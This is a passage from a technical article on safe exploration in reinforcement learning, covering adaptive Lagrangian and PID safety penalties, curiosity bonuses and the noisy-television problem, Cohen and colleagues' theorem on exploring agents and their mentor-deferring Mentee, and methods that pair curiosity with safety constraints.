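| Swimmer | 30.4%, 94.4 | 32.8%, 16.5 | 24.0%, 72.7 |
| Walker2d | 24.6%, 3,364 | 13.6%, 824 | 25.2%, 592 |
| Hopper | 31.5%, 2,611 | 15.7%, 866 | 26.0%, 1,139 |
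| Humanoid | 28.6%, 617 | 28.5%, 1,152 | 24.3%, 606 |
| HalfCheetah | 37.8%, 2,990 | 13.9%, −0.4 | 26.7%, 1,547 |
| Ant | 36.7%, 1,313 | 16.6%, 1,012 | 15.2%, 1,032 |

The same fixed weight was too small to keep Swimmer and Humanoid within the limit, yet it wiped out HalfCheetah's reward. With the learned weight, three robots finished slightly above the limit and the rest finished at or below it. The learned weight did worst on Walker2d, which met the limit without any penalty and earned more than five times as much reward without the penalty as with the learned weight.

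Tessler and colleagues suggest that a large fixed penalty can ruin learning because the agent earns little reward early in training. The penalty then dominates, and the agent may settle on a policy that satisfies the constraint and does nothing else. Starting λ at zero, as they did in the robot tests, avoids this problem, but the agent then receives no penalty for danger at first.

### The Safety Gym comparisons

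Ray and colleagues tested adaptive penalties on a larger scale in Safety Gym. In each of the 18 environments in its main suite, a robot has to reach a goal, press buttons or push a box while avoiding things such as hazardous areas, fragile vases and moving objects. The robot is a simple point, a car or a four-legged machine called Doggo. The layout changes every episode, so an agent can't succeed by memorising a safe path. The safety limit was an average of 25 unsafe steps per 1,000-step episode.

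The penalised version of PPO described earlier is a Lagrangian method. The same method applied to TRPO, another standard algorithm, did slightly better, earning a third of unpenalised PPO's return and violating the limit even less. Constrained policy optimization (CPO), which recalculates its penalty from scratch at every update, is designed to keep each new policy nearly within the constraint. It earned 78% of unpenalised PPO's return, but its violations were 59% as large. Ray and colleagues attribute the violations to approximation errors. The result contradicted the original CPO paper, whose lead author, Joshua Achiam, co-wrote this comparison.

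Averages over all 18 environments don't show how often agents stayed safe by achieving little or nothing. With the Doggo robot, the two Lagrangian methods stayed near the limit but earned 0% and 5% of PPO's return. Ordinary PPO could make Doggo walk, and Lagrangian methods could navigate safely with the simpler robots, but none of the constrained methods learned to do both well. In the environments with the most hazards, the Lagrangian methods earned 13% and 15% of PPO's return across all three robots.

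Ray and colleagues also pointed out that an algorithm with neither a replay buffer nor a model of the environment must keep experiencing unsafe events to learn about them, which limits how far it can reduce accidents in training. They therefore considered methods with a memory or a learned model especially promising. Lipton and colleagues' results suggest that what the algorithm remembers also matters.

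### Overshoot and PID control

The robot in the staircase example fell 135 times while λ was rising, and *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) found the same kind of delay in practice. The standard update adds up past violations, which engineers call integral control. The penalty keeps growing while the cost is above the limit, so it peaks just as the cost returns to the limit. The strong penalty then pushes the cost well below the limit, λ shrinks until the cost rises above the limit again, and the cycle repeats.

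Making λ respond faster isn't a full solution. *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Achiam, 2021) showed that a high learning rate for integral control caused extreme swings in the penalty and lowered the return. Convergence proofs usually require λ to change more slowly than the policy, so the agent can go through many unsafe policies during training.

Stooke and colleagues borrowed a remedy from industrial control systems. If the excess is the measured cost minus the limit, their method sets

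λ = K_I · (sum of past excesses) + K_P · (current excess) + K_D · (latest change in the excess)

with λ never below zero. The three terms are the integral, proportional and derivative terms that give PID control its name. The proportional term is large while the cost is far above the limit and disappears when the cost gets back to it. In their mathematical analysis, it works like friction on a swinging pendulum. The derivative term reacts to the direction of change. Suppose the limit is 25 and the cost jumps from 15 to 23. The integral term still reduces the penalty, because the cost is below the limit, but the derivative term adds 8 · K_D before the limit is broken. It can also make the penalty unstable.

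In a button-pressing task with Doggo, the standard method's cost and penalty oscillated throughout training, while PID control damped the oscillations and greatly reduced violations. Stooke and colleagues reported the best results on Safety Gym at the time. But the cost limit in the Doggo task was 200, eight times Ray and colleagues' limit, so the improvement doesn't show that Doggo could meet the original limit.

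Later evidence for PID control is mixed. *Saute RL* (2022), whose method adds the remaining safety budget to the agent's state, found no significant difference between PID control and the ordinary Lagrangian version of TRPO, even after considerable tuning. The comparison used costs from training. In a driving task, the average cost per episode was 13.7 with PID control, 16.7 with the ordinary version and 19.9 with no safety term, but the worst 1% of episodes cost at least 83 with PID control and at least 64 with the ordinary version.

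Two other methods in that test did much better. A Lagrangian method based on CVaR had an average cost of 1.0, and the method that tracks the remaining budget had an average of 0.2. Both earned slightly less task reward than the ordinary Lagrangian version. The budget method's average was low because unsafe episodes were rare. At most one episode in a hundred had any cost, but those that did must have averaged at least 22.

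Adaptive penalties also fell short on Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym, in the tests by McCarthy and colleagues (2025) and Lin and colleagues (2026) described earlier.

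## How curiosity rewards work and why they can lead into danger

Penalties steer an agent away from harm it has already experienced, but they give it no reason to look for anything new. If rewards are rare, an agent that explores at random may never find one, and then it has nothing to learn from. With a curiosity bonus, the agent learns from

r + b · i

where r is the original reward, i is the bonus and b sets the bonus's weight. The main methods differ in what they treat as new.

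### Four measures of novelty

The simplest bonus uses *visit counts*:

i = 1/√n(s)

Here n(s) is the number of times the agent has visited state s. The robot earns a bonus of 1 on its first visit to a square and 0.1 on its hundredth. Counting visits works in a small grid, but a robot with a camera hardly ever sees exactly the same image twice, so nearly every state would count as new.

*Prediction error* avoids counting. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, rewarded an agent for failing to predict the consequences of its own actions:

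i = (η/2) · ‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖²

φ(s′) is a list of numbers that summarises the next image, φ̂(s′) is the agent's prediction of that list, and η is a scaling factor. To get the summary, they trained a network to work out from two successive images which action the agent had taken. Such a network has no reason to represent things that have nothing to do with the agent, such as leaves moving in the wind.

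One test of the curiosity bonus used a nine-room maze based on the video game Doom, where the only reward was for reaching a goal. When the agents started 270 steps from the goal, the curious agent learned to reach it in every run, while an ordinary agent never did. From 350 steps away, the curious agent succeeded in two of its runs and the ordinary agent in none, but each had only three runs.

*Random network distillation* (RND) turns novelty into an artificial prediction problem. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, took a network f with random weights that never change, and trained a second network f̂ to reproduce its output on whatever the agent observed:

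i = ‖f̂(s′) − f(s′)‖²

The error is small for observations similar to those in the training data and large for unfamiliar ones. It behaves somewhat like a visit count, but *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) notes that it is a distance in a learned space and that no one can predict how quickly it will shrink with repeated visits.

RND became popular largely because of its results on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which rewards can be hundreds of steps apart. An agent with RND averaged 8,152 points, compared with 2,497 for the same learning algorithm without a bonus and 4,753 for an average human player. Burda and colleagues believed it was the first method to beat the human average without demonstrations or access to the game's internal state.

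*Information gain* measures how much an observation changes the agent's beliefs. The agent keeps a probability distribution over possible models of its environment, and the bonus is the distance between the distributions after and before the observation:

i = KL( p(θ | old data and new observation) ‖ p(θ | old data) )

θ stands for the unknown features of the environment, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. It is zero if the agent has learned nothing. Exact calculation is impractical for large neural networks, so a common substitute trains several networks to predict the next state and uses the variance of their predictions as the bonus. This *ensemble disagreement* is high where the networks have had little data and falls as they converge on the same answer.

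### The noisy television

Suppose the robot finds a television that shows a new random picture whenever it presses a button on the remote. The robot can never predict the next picture, so a bonus for raw prediction error never runs out, and the robot may never leave. A bonus based on visit counts has the same problem if every picture is different. Researchers call this the noisy-television problem, and *Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ladosz, Weng and colleagues, 2022) also calls it the "couch potato problem".

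The robot confuses inherent randomness with model uncertainty. Information gain resists this mistake better than prediction error does, as a fair coin illustrates. The best prediction for the coin is 0.5, which gives a squared error of 0.25 on the first toss and still 0.25 on the thousandth. An agent that starts with no idea of the coin's bias expects to gain 0.28 bits of information from the first toss. After a hundred evenly split tosses, it expects about 0.007 bits from the next one, and after a thousand, about 0.0007.

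Information gain also favours quieter places from the start. In the linear model that Schultheis, Belousov and colleagues (2019), in *Receding Horizon Curiosity*, use, the variance of a prediction is the sum of a noise variance and a model variance. If the noise level is known, the expected information gain from one observation is

½ · log₂(1 + model variance / noise variance)

Suppose two places both have a model variance of 1, but the noise variance is 4 in the first and 0.25 in the second. An agent that seeks raw uncertainty goes to the first, where the total variance is 5 rather than 1.25. An agent that seeks information goes to the second, where the expected information gain is 1.16 bits rather than 0.16.

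*Not all uncertainty is alike* (2026) proves that, for an agent that learns about its options by trying them, the optimal exploration bonus never rises as observations become noisier. An agent with clean observations could add noise to them itself and copy any strategy available to an agent with noisy ones, so noise cannot make exploring more valuable.

Real systems do get stuck this way. Burda and colleagues also trained an agent on Montezuma's Revenge with a bonus for failing to predict the next observation, and it scored only 400. The game sometimes repeated the agent's previous action at random, so near a doorway the agent couldn't predict which room it would be in next, and it ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. RND avoids this trap because the random network always gives the same output for the same observation.

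RND is still vulnerable to noise that keeps producing new observations. In *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025), an agent with RND spent roughly two to four times as long in a room with a noisy television as an agent trained with a goal-based method. Their success rates on the task fell by similar amounts, about 11% and 8%.

Pathak and colleagues' features are a partial solution. Their agent still achieved a perfect score in the 270-step maze when white noise covered 40% of its view. But those features only filter out noise that is unrelated to the agent's actions, so they don't filter out noise that the agent controls with a remote. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) demonstrated this weakness in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, using a maze with a television that the agent could operate.

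Methods that estimate information gain from model uncertainty eventually stop being drawn to noise, but only after wasting many samples on it, according to *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025). The paper instead proposes rewarding learning progress, which is the expected error of the agent's previous model minus that of its current one. The agent can't keep improving its predictions of a noisy television, so the bonus disappears. The paper reports that its agent explored more of a noisy maze and scored higher in noisy Atari games than existing methods. However, Ladosz and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which rewarding prediction error worked better than rewarding learning progress, so the advantage may depend on how much noise there is and how well the algorithm measures progress.

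For a robot, the source of noise can be dangerous. On the wet patch beside the stairs, even the best prediction of whether the robot will slip has an average squared error of 0.05 × 0.95 ≈ 0.048, while on a dry floor the error falls to zero. A reward for raw prediction error would therefore keep drawing the robot back to the wet patch, whereas a reward for controllability, described earlier, would steer it away. A reward for information gain would eventually fade, but only after the robot had slipped often enough to learn the slip rate.

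### Why the unknown attracts a curious agent

Solving the noise problem would not make curiosity safe. None of the four bonuses measures harm, and all of them tend to be largest where the agent knows least. If the robot has crossed each square of the floor a hundred times, its count bonus there is 0.1, but the bonus for the bottom of the stairwell is still 1. The robot doesn't yet know about the −100 penalty for a fall, so the penalty can't offset that bonus.

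The same hazard exists in methods based on *optimism in the face of uncertainty*, which assume that a poorly known action is as good as the evidence allows. Hao, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe the classic version, in which the agent picks the action with the highest upper confidence bound:

Q(a) + √( −ln k / 2N(a) )

N(a) is the number of times the agent has tried the action, and k is a constant below 1 that sets how optimistic the agent is. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, k is 0.05, and a safe action has averaged 0.5 over a hundred trials. Its score is 0.62. The agent has tried a second action once, and it fell and earned 0, but that action's score is 1.22. The agent will keep choosing the second action until it has fallen four times in total.

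R-max, mentioned in the first section, is more optimistic still. Until the agent has tried a step a set number of times, the algorithm plans as if that step leads to the largest possible reward forever. In the first staircase example, the largest reward is the 20 points for docking, so with γ = 0.9 an untried step over the edge has a planned value of 20/(1 − 0.9) = 200, while docking is worth at most 20 because it ends the episode. If the algorithm requires five trials of each step, the robot has to fall five times before the algorithm replaces the assumed value with one based on what happened. According to Cohen, Catt and Hutter's paper, it is well known that agents built to learn with little loss in ergodic environments fall into traps when an environment contains them.

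Game-playing agents show a milder form of this attraction. Once Burda and colleagues' RND agent had collected all the rewards it could get reliably, it often kept interacting with dangerous objects. In Montezuma's Revenge, it jumped back and forth over a rolling skull, moved in between laser gates and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues suggest that such states stayed novel because they are hard to reach, so the agent rarely encountered them. The bonus also sometimes rose sharply when the agent lost a life.

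Designers can weaken an agent's incentive to survive by counting curiosity rewards beyond the end of an episode. Burda and colleagues let the curiosity return continue past "game over" into the next game. They argued that a player attempting a difficult jump towards a secret room would otherwise be too cautious, because losing would forfeit every future discovery. The change helped their agents find more rooms. But suppose a real robot expects bonuses of 0.5 per step with a discount factor of 0.99, for a discounted total of 50. If a fall ends the bonuses, the robot loses all 50 by falling. That deterrent largely disappears when the calculation assumes that exploration continues after a fall, even if the fall wrecks the robot.

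Curiosity can also teach an agent to stay alive. Pathak and colleagues trained an agent to play Super Mario Bros. with no reward except curiosity, and it learned to dodge and kill enemies and to cross more than 30% of the first level. The study of 54 environments found a similar effect and describes death as something "to be avoided only if it is boring". Death was boring because it returned the agent to the start of the game, which it already knew well. This protection depends on the restart, and it works only after the agent has died often enough to find the start boring. Pathak's Mario agent also kept falling into a pit that it could cross only with a precise sequence of 15 to 20 key presses, and it never got past it.

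### Fewer trials, but where?

The best safety argument for curiosity is that it could replace random trials with informative ones. Suppose the end of a corridor is 20 steps away. A robot that steps forwards or backwards at random needs about 400 steps on average to reach it, while a robot that always heads for unvisited squares needs 20. If each step carries a 0.1% risk of an accident, the chance of at least one accident is about 33% over 400 steps and 2% over 20.

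Schultheis and colleagues provide some evidence that directed exploration reduces the experience an agent needs. Their algorithm plans a sequence of actions to learn as much as possible about the environment, carries it out, updates its model and plans again. In three standard control tasks (a car in a valley, a pendulum and a pole on a cart), it learned an accurate model faster than both random exploration and agents that received bonuses for prediction error or information gain. It also performed better on the tasks early on.

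They did not measure safety, however, and the saving in the corridor example disappears if the curious robot's steps are twenty times as dangerous. That could happen, because informative actions are often extreme. In the pendulum task, the explored region grew from episode to episode as the agent tried to reach more distant states. This is harmless in simulation, but a real machine may break at the limits of its range.

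Curiosity doesn't always reduce the number of trials an agent needs. Hao and colleagues found that it can greatly improve exploration when rewards are rare, but can worsen performance in ordinary environments because the agent is no longer pursuing only the task. Burda and colleagues trained most of their RND agents on 1.97 billion frames of play, far too many for a robot that could be damaged. The case for curiosity as a safety measure is therefore strongest where rewards are scarce, the designer has already blocked access to the worst dangers, and penalties or constraints address the others.

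### An agent that has to try everything

The theorem by Cohen and colleagues, mentioned in the first section, shows what happens when exploration has no limit. It concerns agents that are *asymptotically optimal*, which means that in every computable environment, with probability 1,

V*(h) − V(h) → 0

Here h is everything that has happened so far, V*(h) is the best value achievable from that point, and V(h) is the value of the agent's own policy. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and values are scaled so that a value of 1 means receiving the maximum reward forever.

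The theorem requires that no course of action in the true environment leads to a value that approaches 1, a condition the paper calls "No Heaven". The agent may still receive the maximum reward infinitely often, as long as it does not receive nearly maximal rewards almost all the time.

An asymptotically optimal agent must try everything infinitely often. Suppose it jumped into the stairwell only a hundred times in its whole life and survived each jump. Now imagine a second world, identical except that the 101st jump leads to maximum rewards forever. This world is computable, and the agent's experience is the same in both worlds because it never makes the 101st jump. In the second world, the best achievable value at the top of the stairs is always 1, but the agent's value stays clearly below 1 because of the No Heaven assumption. The gap never closes, so the agent is not asymptotically optimal.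 The same argument works for any number of jumps and for any computable plan of any fixed length, as long as the situation in which the plan begins keeps recurring.

If each attempt at some plan has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent, the chance of surviving a thousand attempts is at most 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004, and the chance of surviving infinitely many is zero. The agent can avoid destruction only if such opportunities stop occurring. Cohen and colleagues call an agent incapacitated when it will never again have a recognisable opportunity to destroy itself with even a small fixed probability. The theorem applies to any event, so for each conceivable event, the agent eventually either makes it happen or loses access to it. A weaker version of the theorem covers agents whose average gap from the optimum shrinks to zero.

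Choosing a better curiosity bonus doesn't avoid this result. Two of the asymptotically optimal agents that the paper discusses, BayesExp and Inq, explore by seeking information gain, and both have to try everything. An agent that weighs what it might gain by exploring against the reward it gives up can stop. In one of the paper's examples, a familiar action always gives a reward of 0.5, while another gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent initially assigns a 50% chance that the second action will never give a reward. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying it once at the start raises the expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. If the action still gives 0 at step 100, the chance that it will ever give a reward is down to 1 in 103, and another try would lower the expected value to at most 0.46. A sensible agent then stops trying it, even though it might be missing a higher reward.

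The theorem shows that an agent cannot be both eventually optimal in every computable environment and safe if its environment offers repeated chances of destruction. For practical systems, this is a warning about pursuing such optimality rather than a forecast of destruction. The theorem doesn't specify how soon the agent will be destroyed, so a robot with a ten-year working life might never reach that point. Ordinary algorithms also fall far short of this optimality. Epsilon-greedy exploration, for instance, can miss events that are possible only at increasingly rare moments. Losing access to an event can also be harmless. For example, a locked gate at the top of the stairs would satisfy the theorem for the event "the robot falls down these stairs".

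### Letting a mentor explore

Cohen and colleagues' alternative, *Mentee*, also uses information gain, but as a reason to ask for help. Mentee keeps one probability distribution over possible environments and another over the ways its mentor might behave. At each step it calculates how much it expects to learn from watching the mentor act, and hands over control with probability

P(defer) = Σₘ Σₖ 1/(m²(m + 1)) · min( 1, (η/m) · G(m, k) )

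G(m, k) is the expected information gain from m steps of mentoring, as calculated k steps ago, with k running from 0 to m − 1. The constant η sets how readily Mentee defers. The weights 1/(m²(m + 1)) add up to 1, so the result is always a valid probability. If η = 0.1, an expected gain of 2 bits from a single step of mentoring adds ½ × 0.2 = 0.1 to the probability. Including earlier values of G makes Mentee more likely to finish a useful spell of mentoring. When Mentee doesn't defer, it takes the action with the highest expected return under its current beliefs.

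The paper proves that, with probability 1, the probability of deferring falls to zero and Mentee's value in the long run is at least as high as the mentor's. The first result holds because Mentee starts with a finite amount of uncertainty, so it can't keep deferring at a substantial rate, which would give it infinite information. The second holds because once Mentee has almost nothing left to learn from the mentor, it can predict accurately what following the mentor would achieve, and it would switch if its own plan were doing worse. The proof requires that Mentee's set of possibilities include the true environment and the mentor's real policy, and that rewards far in the future count for little.

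The experiment used a 10 × 10 grid with walls, traps and reward dispensers. Each cell had a 20% chance of containing a trap, and an agent that entered one received a reward of −30 at every step forever. The dispensers were at least five moves from the start and gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 simulations, Mentee earned more than the mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, BayesExp, Inq and Thompson sampling. Those three agents explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor on about 6.7% of steps.

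Only Mentee had a mentor who knew where the traps were, so the result mainly shows the value of a mentor. It doesn't show that information gain is the best way to decide when to ask. A comparison with an agent that deferred at random on 6.7% of steps would have tested that. Mentee also needs to calculate with probabilities over entire environments, which the experiment could only approximate, even with only a hundred cells.

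Cohen and colleagues state that Mentee's exploration is safe if the mentor is, but that the agent as a whole has no such guarantee. It could wrongly conclude that an untested action is good and walk into a trap while trying to earn reward. They accept that a mentor who can recognise every dangerous action in time should block those actions and leave the rest to the agent. They have the mentor act instead, reasoning that people may avoid some dangerous sequences of actions only because these are complicated and unfamiliar, and might not recognise the danger if an agent began one.

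## Combining curiosity with caution

Cohen and colleagues' Mentee leaves most of its exploring to a mentor. An agent that explores for itself needs a reason both to try new things and to be cautious. A designer can supply both by adding a curiosity bonus and a safety penalty to the same reward, but an agent that has to learn the penalty from experience learns it only after doing something unsafe.

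### The bonus comes before the penalty

Suppose the robot earns a bonus of 1/√n for its nth visit to a square, minus a danger estimate D, which is the average harm per visit there so far and starts at zero. On the wet patch beside the stairs, 5% of visits end in a fall, and a fall counts as a harm of 100. The first fall comes on the twentieth visit on average, and by then the robot has collected bonuses worth 7.6 with nothing subtracted. D then jumps to 5, while the bonus has shrunk to 0.22, so the penalty discourages the robot from returning only after it has fallen.

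A smaller bonus doesn't solve the problem, because if two squares otherwise look equally good, even a bonus of 0.01 outweighs a penalty of zero. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) notes that if failure is the only safety signal, an agent that learns purely from its own trials must fail a few times. To avoid these failures, the agent has to learn about danger from milder accidents, from knowledge it has at the start, or from an expert who steps in.

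### Curiosity about small impacts

Putting both terms in one reward can work when harm comes in degrees. Huang, Zambelli and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Gentle Object Manipulation with Curiosity-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a five-fingered robot hand to press a block with a force of more than 5 newtons, roughly the weight of half a kilogram. The hand earned 1 point for succeeding. To protect the hand and the block, they penalised sudden increases in force. If the force on a finger rises by m newtons in one time step, the penalty is

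p = m · (1 − a(m)), where a(m) = 1/(1 + exp(2(m − 2)))

The function a(m) measures how acceptable an impact is, from 1 for a light touch to 0 for a hard blow. A rise of 1 newton carries a penalty of 0.12, so a finger that builds up to 5 newtons in five equal steps receives a total penalty of 0.6, while one that hits the block with 5 newtons at once receives 5.0. Pressing gently therefore scores about 0.4 points and hitting the block scores about −4.

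With the penalty alone, the simulated hand learned to avoid touching anything, because it was penalized for contact before it ever earned the point for pressing.

Huang and colleagues then compared two kinds of curiosity. The first rewarded the hand when its next position, movement or touch readings differed from what an ensemble of networks had predicted. This didn't help, because the hand could earn the reward by moving its fingers into unusual positions while hardly touching the block. Pathak and colleagues' curiosity bonus didn't help either.

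The second kind rewarded the hand for surprises about the penalty itself. For any impact with a penalty of size p, the penalty and the bonus together come to

a′(p) · surprise − (1 − a′(p)) · p

where a′ has the same shape as a but measures how acceptable a penalty is. Suppose the surprise is worth 1.5 and a′ is 0.5 at a penalty of 2. A light knock with a penalty of 0.5 then brings a reward of about 1.4, while a hard knock with a penalty of 5 still costs about 5. The hand has a reason to investigate light contact but not to find out exactly how bad a hard blow is.

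With this bonus, the hand learned to press the block gently, and it learned as quickly as a hand trained without any penalty. It also learned a harder version in which the block broke if the force rose by more than 3 newtons at once. A hand trained only on the task reward failed that version because it broke the block a few times and then avoided it. On a real hand, over 25,000 training steps, curiosity about the penalty again worked better than curiosity about movement.

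The penalty also made training gentler. In simulations without a task reward, the largest impact in a trial was between 5 and 15 newtons when the hand had only curiosity about movement, and between 0 and 5 newtons when the penalty was added to either kind of curiosity. Huang and colleagues do not report how many fragile blocks each version broke while learning.

Huang and colleagues also reversed the usual order of reward and penalty, applying the penalty from the start and adding the curiosity reward only after 20,000 training steps in simulation, or 8,000 on the real hand, so that the predictions could improve first. This order is useful only because a light knock does little damage and gives information about harder ones, whereas the robot at the top of the stairs can't practise on a mild fall. The curiosity reward also cancels part of the penalty, and they note that a more permissive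 a′ makes the task easier to learn but increases the average impact.

### Exploring only where there is a way back

A designer can instead leave the curiosity bonus alone and limit where the agent may pursue it. Moldovan and Abbeel's requirement that the agent be able to return home takes this form:

maximise E[Σ γᵗ(rₜ + bonusₜ)] subject to P(the agent can return home) ≥ δ

The probability accounts for both random outcomes and the agent's uncertainty about the environment, and is calculated on the assumption that someone may recall the agent at any moment. The method can use any exploration bonus, including the very optimistic one from R-max.

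Moldovan and Abbeel proved that deciding whether such a policy exists is NP-hard, which means that no known method can do it efficiently in every case. They therefore replaced the condition with a stricter one that a computer can check. Their method plans with the average of the environments that the agent considers possible, but subtracts a correction for each step:

correction = Σ E[ max(0, P̄(s′) − P(s′)) ]

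Here P(s′) is the unknown probability that the step leads to s′, P̄(s′) is its average over the possible environments, and the sum is over every s′ the step could lead to.

Suppose the robot's only way home is through a door. It believes there is a 50% chance that the door always opens from the far side and a 50% chance that it never does. The average chance of return is 0.5 and the correction is also 0.5, so the method treats the chance of return as zero. If the robot instead knows that the door opens at random half the time and allows only one attempt, the correction is zero and the chance of return stays at 0.5. The correction therefore penalises model uncertainty but not inherent randomness. It can be too strict, since the average chance of return is 0.5 in both cases.

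The restriction applies to whole policies rather than individual squares because the same risky step may be acceptable once but not repeatedly.

The method eases the timing problem by letting the agent learn about places before it visits them. Its beliefs can link places, so evidence about one slope also changes what it expects of similar slopes. In experiments that included simulated Martian terrain, the method explored better than standard methods, which can get stuck permanently. However, it calculates the return probability from the agent's own beliefs, so δ is no guide to the real risk if those beliefs wrongly rule out a hazard.

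*Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar rule to robots that may skid or push objects unpredictably. The robot may enter a state only if the state is safe and the robot can safely reach it and return to its starting region. The robot doesn't know in advance how dangerous each place is, but the method assumes that danger changes gradually with distance. For example, if the danger level is 2 where the robot stands, can rise by at most 1 per metre and becomes unacceptable above 5, everything within 3 metres is acceptable. A stairwell breaks this assumption unless the robot measures something that changes gradually, such as its distance from the edge. The method also assumes that the robot knows the probabilities of skidding.

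### Exploring before there is a task

An agent can also explore before it has a task, so that it can use what it learns for many tasks later. *Risk Aversion and Guided Exploration in Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, 2023), a doctoral thesis at Delft University of Technology, covers this *task-agnostic* exploration among other topics. The thesis is motivated by dangerous problems for which no simulator is accurate enough.

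Yang and Spaan's method, constrained entropy maximisation, replaces the task reward with a measure of how evenly the agent spreads its visits:

maximise H(visits) subject to expected cost ≤ d

H is the entropy, which is highest when the agent visits everything equally often. With four squares, equal visits give an entropy of 2 bits. If one square is dangerous and the robot can spend at most 4% of its steps there, the best split is 4% in that square and 32% in each of the others, for an entropy of 1.76 bits. The robot uses the full 4% because each visit to the dangerous square makes its experience more even. *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026) describes Yang and Spaan's work as empirical, in contrast to theoretical work on entropy that proves results but ignores safety constraints.

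### Counting uncertainty as both reward and risk

The algorithm in As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), *ActSafe*, uses model uncertainty twice. The agent learns a model that predicts the next state as μ(s, a), with an uncertainty of σ(s, a). It treats a model f as plausible if

|f(s, a) − μ(s, a)| ≤ β · σ(s, a)

for every state and action, where β sets the level of confidence. The agent then chooses its policy by two rules:

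exploration reward = E[ Σ ‖σ(sₜ, aₜ)‖ ]

estimated cost = the highest E[ Σ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] under any plausible model

The method looks for the policy with the highest exploration reward among those it can show to be within the cost limit d. A large σ makes an action more attractive, but it also widens the range of plausible models, which tends to raise the estimated cost.

Suppose the model predicts that a step will leave the robot 20 cm from the stairwell. If β · σ is 5 cm, every plausible model predicts that the robot will be at least 15 cm from the edge, so it may take the step. If β · σ is 30 cm, some plausible models predict that it will go over the edge. The curiosity reward favours the more uncertain step, but the cost limit rules it out until data from safer steps have narrowed the range of predictions.

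Curiosity also helps the agent prove that more policies are safe. An agent that pursued only the task reward might never collect the data needed to show that a better route is safe, particularly if the data lie in a part of the room that offers no reward. ActSafe therefore explores for a fixed number of episodes before it pursues the task.

As and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the limit in every training episode, and that the agent finds a nearly optimal policy after finitely many episodes. The proof makes several assumptions:

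- The designer supplies at least one policy that is already safe.
- The rewards and costs are known, and costs change gradually from one state to the next.
- The environment's response to actions is smooth, in a precise mathematical sense.
- The random noise follows a normal distribution.
- The model's uncertainty estimates are reliable. They are if the agent uses a suitable Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an error range with each prediction.

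The second assumption removes much of the timing problem, because the danger of the stairwell is already known and the robot only has to learn how its own movements work. For tasks with camera images, As and colleagues also built a version with neural networks. They report significantly fewer violations with it, which is a weaker result than the theorem.

### Starting from a cautious policy

Wendl and colleagues object that ActSafe may perform badly at the task while it explores, and that it first has to learn a policy unrelated to the task. Their algorithm, which hands control to a cautious backup policy before the cost reaches the limit, combines exploration with the task from the start. It adds the same uncertainty to the reward and to the cost:

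planning reward = r + λ₁ · ‖σ‖

cautious cost = c + λ₂ · ‖σ‖

The agent calculates the cautious cost for its backup policy. It trains in its learned model, where an episode ends as soon as the backup policy would have to take over. The agent then receives a low estimate of the reward the backup policy would earn from there. If the backup policy would earn 5 by following the wall and a safe shortcut would earn 11, the agent has a reason to learn the shortcut and avoid triggering the backup.

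The safety guarantee requires assumptions like ActSafe's, except that the designer supplies a backup policy that is cautious from every state. The proof also needs a very large λ₂. For a state described by four numbers, with γ = 0.99, β = 2, costs of at most 1 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the formula can give a λ₂ of about 5,900. An uncertainty of 0.001 would then add 5.9 to the cost of a step. An agent with this setting would depend on its backup policy until its model was almost perfect.

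The experiments used ensembles of neural networks. Wendl and colleagues trained the backup policies on altered versions of five simulated tasks, then let the agents learn in the unaltered versions. Their algorithm was the only one that stayed within the cost limit in all five, and it earned at least as much reward as any competitor that met the limit. They also tested it on a small remote-controlled car that had to drive around three tyres. Over five runs, the car stayed within the limit during training and eventually earned about twice as much reward as the backup policy.

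### Checking a policy in many sampled models

In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue that such methods are often too cautious and need careful tuning of the curiosity bonus. They draw several possible models at random and require the policy to meet the cost limit, with a small safety margin, in every one, instead of adding uncertainty to the cost.

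They also replace the curiosity bonus with a constraint. The agent maximises the task reward, provided that its route passes through enough uncertainty to teach it something:

maximise expected reward subject to E[Σ ‖σ‖] ≥ a chosen minimum

If the policy that appears best is already informative enough, the agent follows it. If no safe policy is informative enough, the agent has little left to learn and stops exploring.

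Vignola and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the limit throughout training. The proof requires enough samples for at least one to be close to the real environment, and the number required grows exponentially with the number of state variables. In a case where 95% confidence takes about 66,000 samples, doubling the number of state variables raises the requirement to about 1.5 billion. Vignola and colleagues found that far fewer samples worked in practice, but their theorem doesn't cover those smaller numbers.

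They also prove that the final policy is nearly optimal, but only among policies the agent can reach from its starting policy through a continuous series of safe ones. A robot that starts with a route to the left of the stairwell may never learn a better route to the right, because gradually shifting the route would take it across the stairwell.

The algorithm stayed within the cost limit throughout training in two simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and a pole on a cart. A version that checked only the average model exceeded the limit in both. On the pendulum, the algorithm found a near-optimal policy faster than ActSafe did with three or five episodes of pure exploration. Starting from recorded trips, it also improved a real race car's driving within the cost limit. The cost there was the energy lost in collisions, so the limit allowed some contact with the tyres.

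### Surprise as a reason to hand over control

All the designs above except Shinde and colleagues' encourage the agent to seek out something new or uncertain. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving*, instead use surprise to make a self-driving agent more likely to hand control to an expert, and they don't reward the agent for being surprised.

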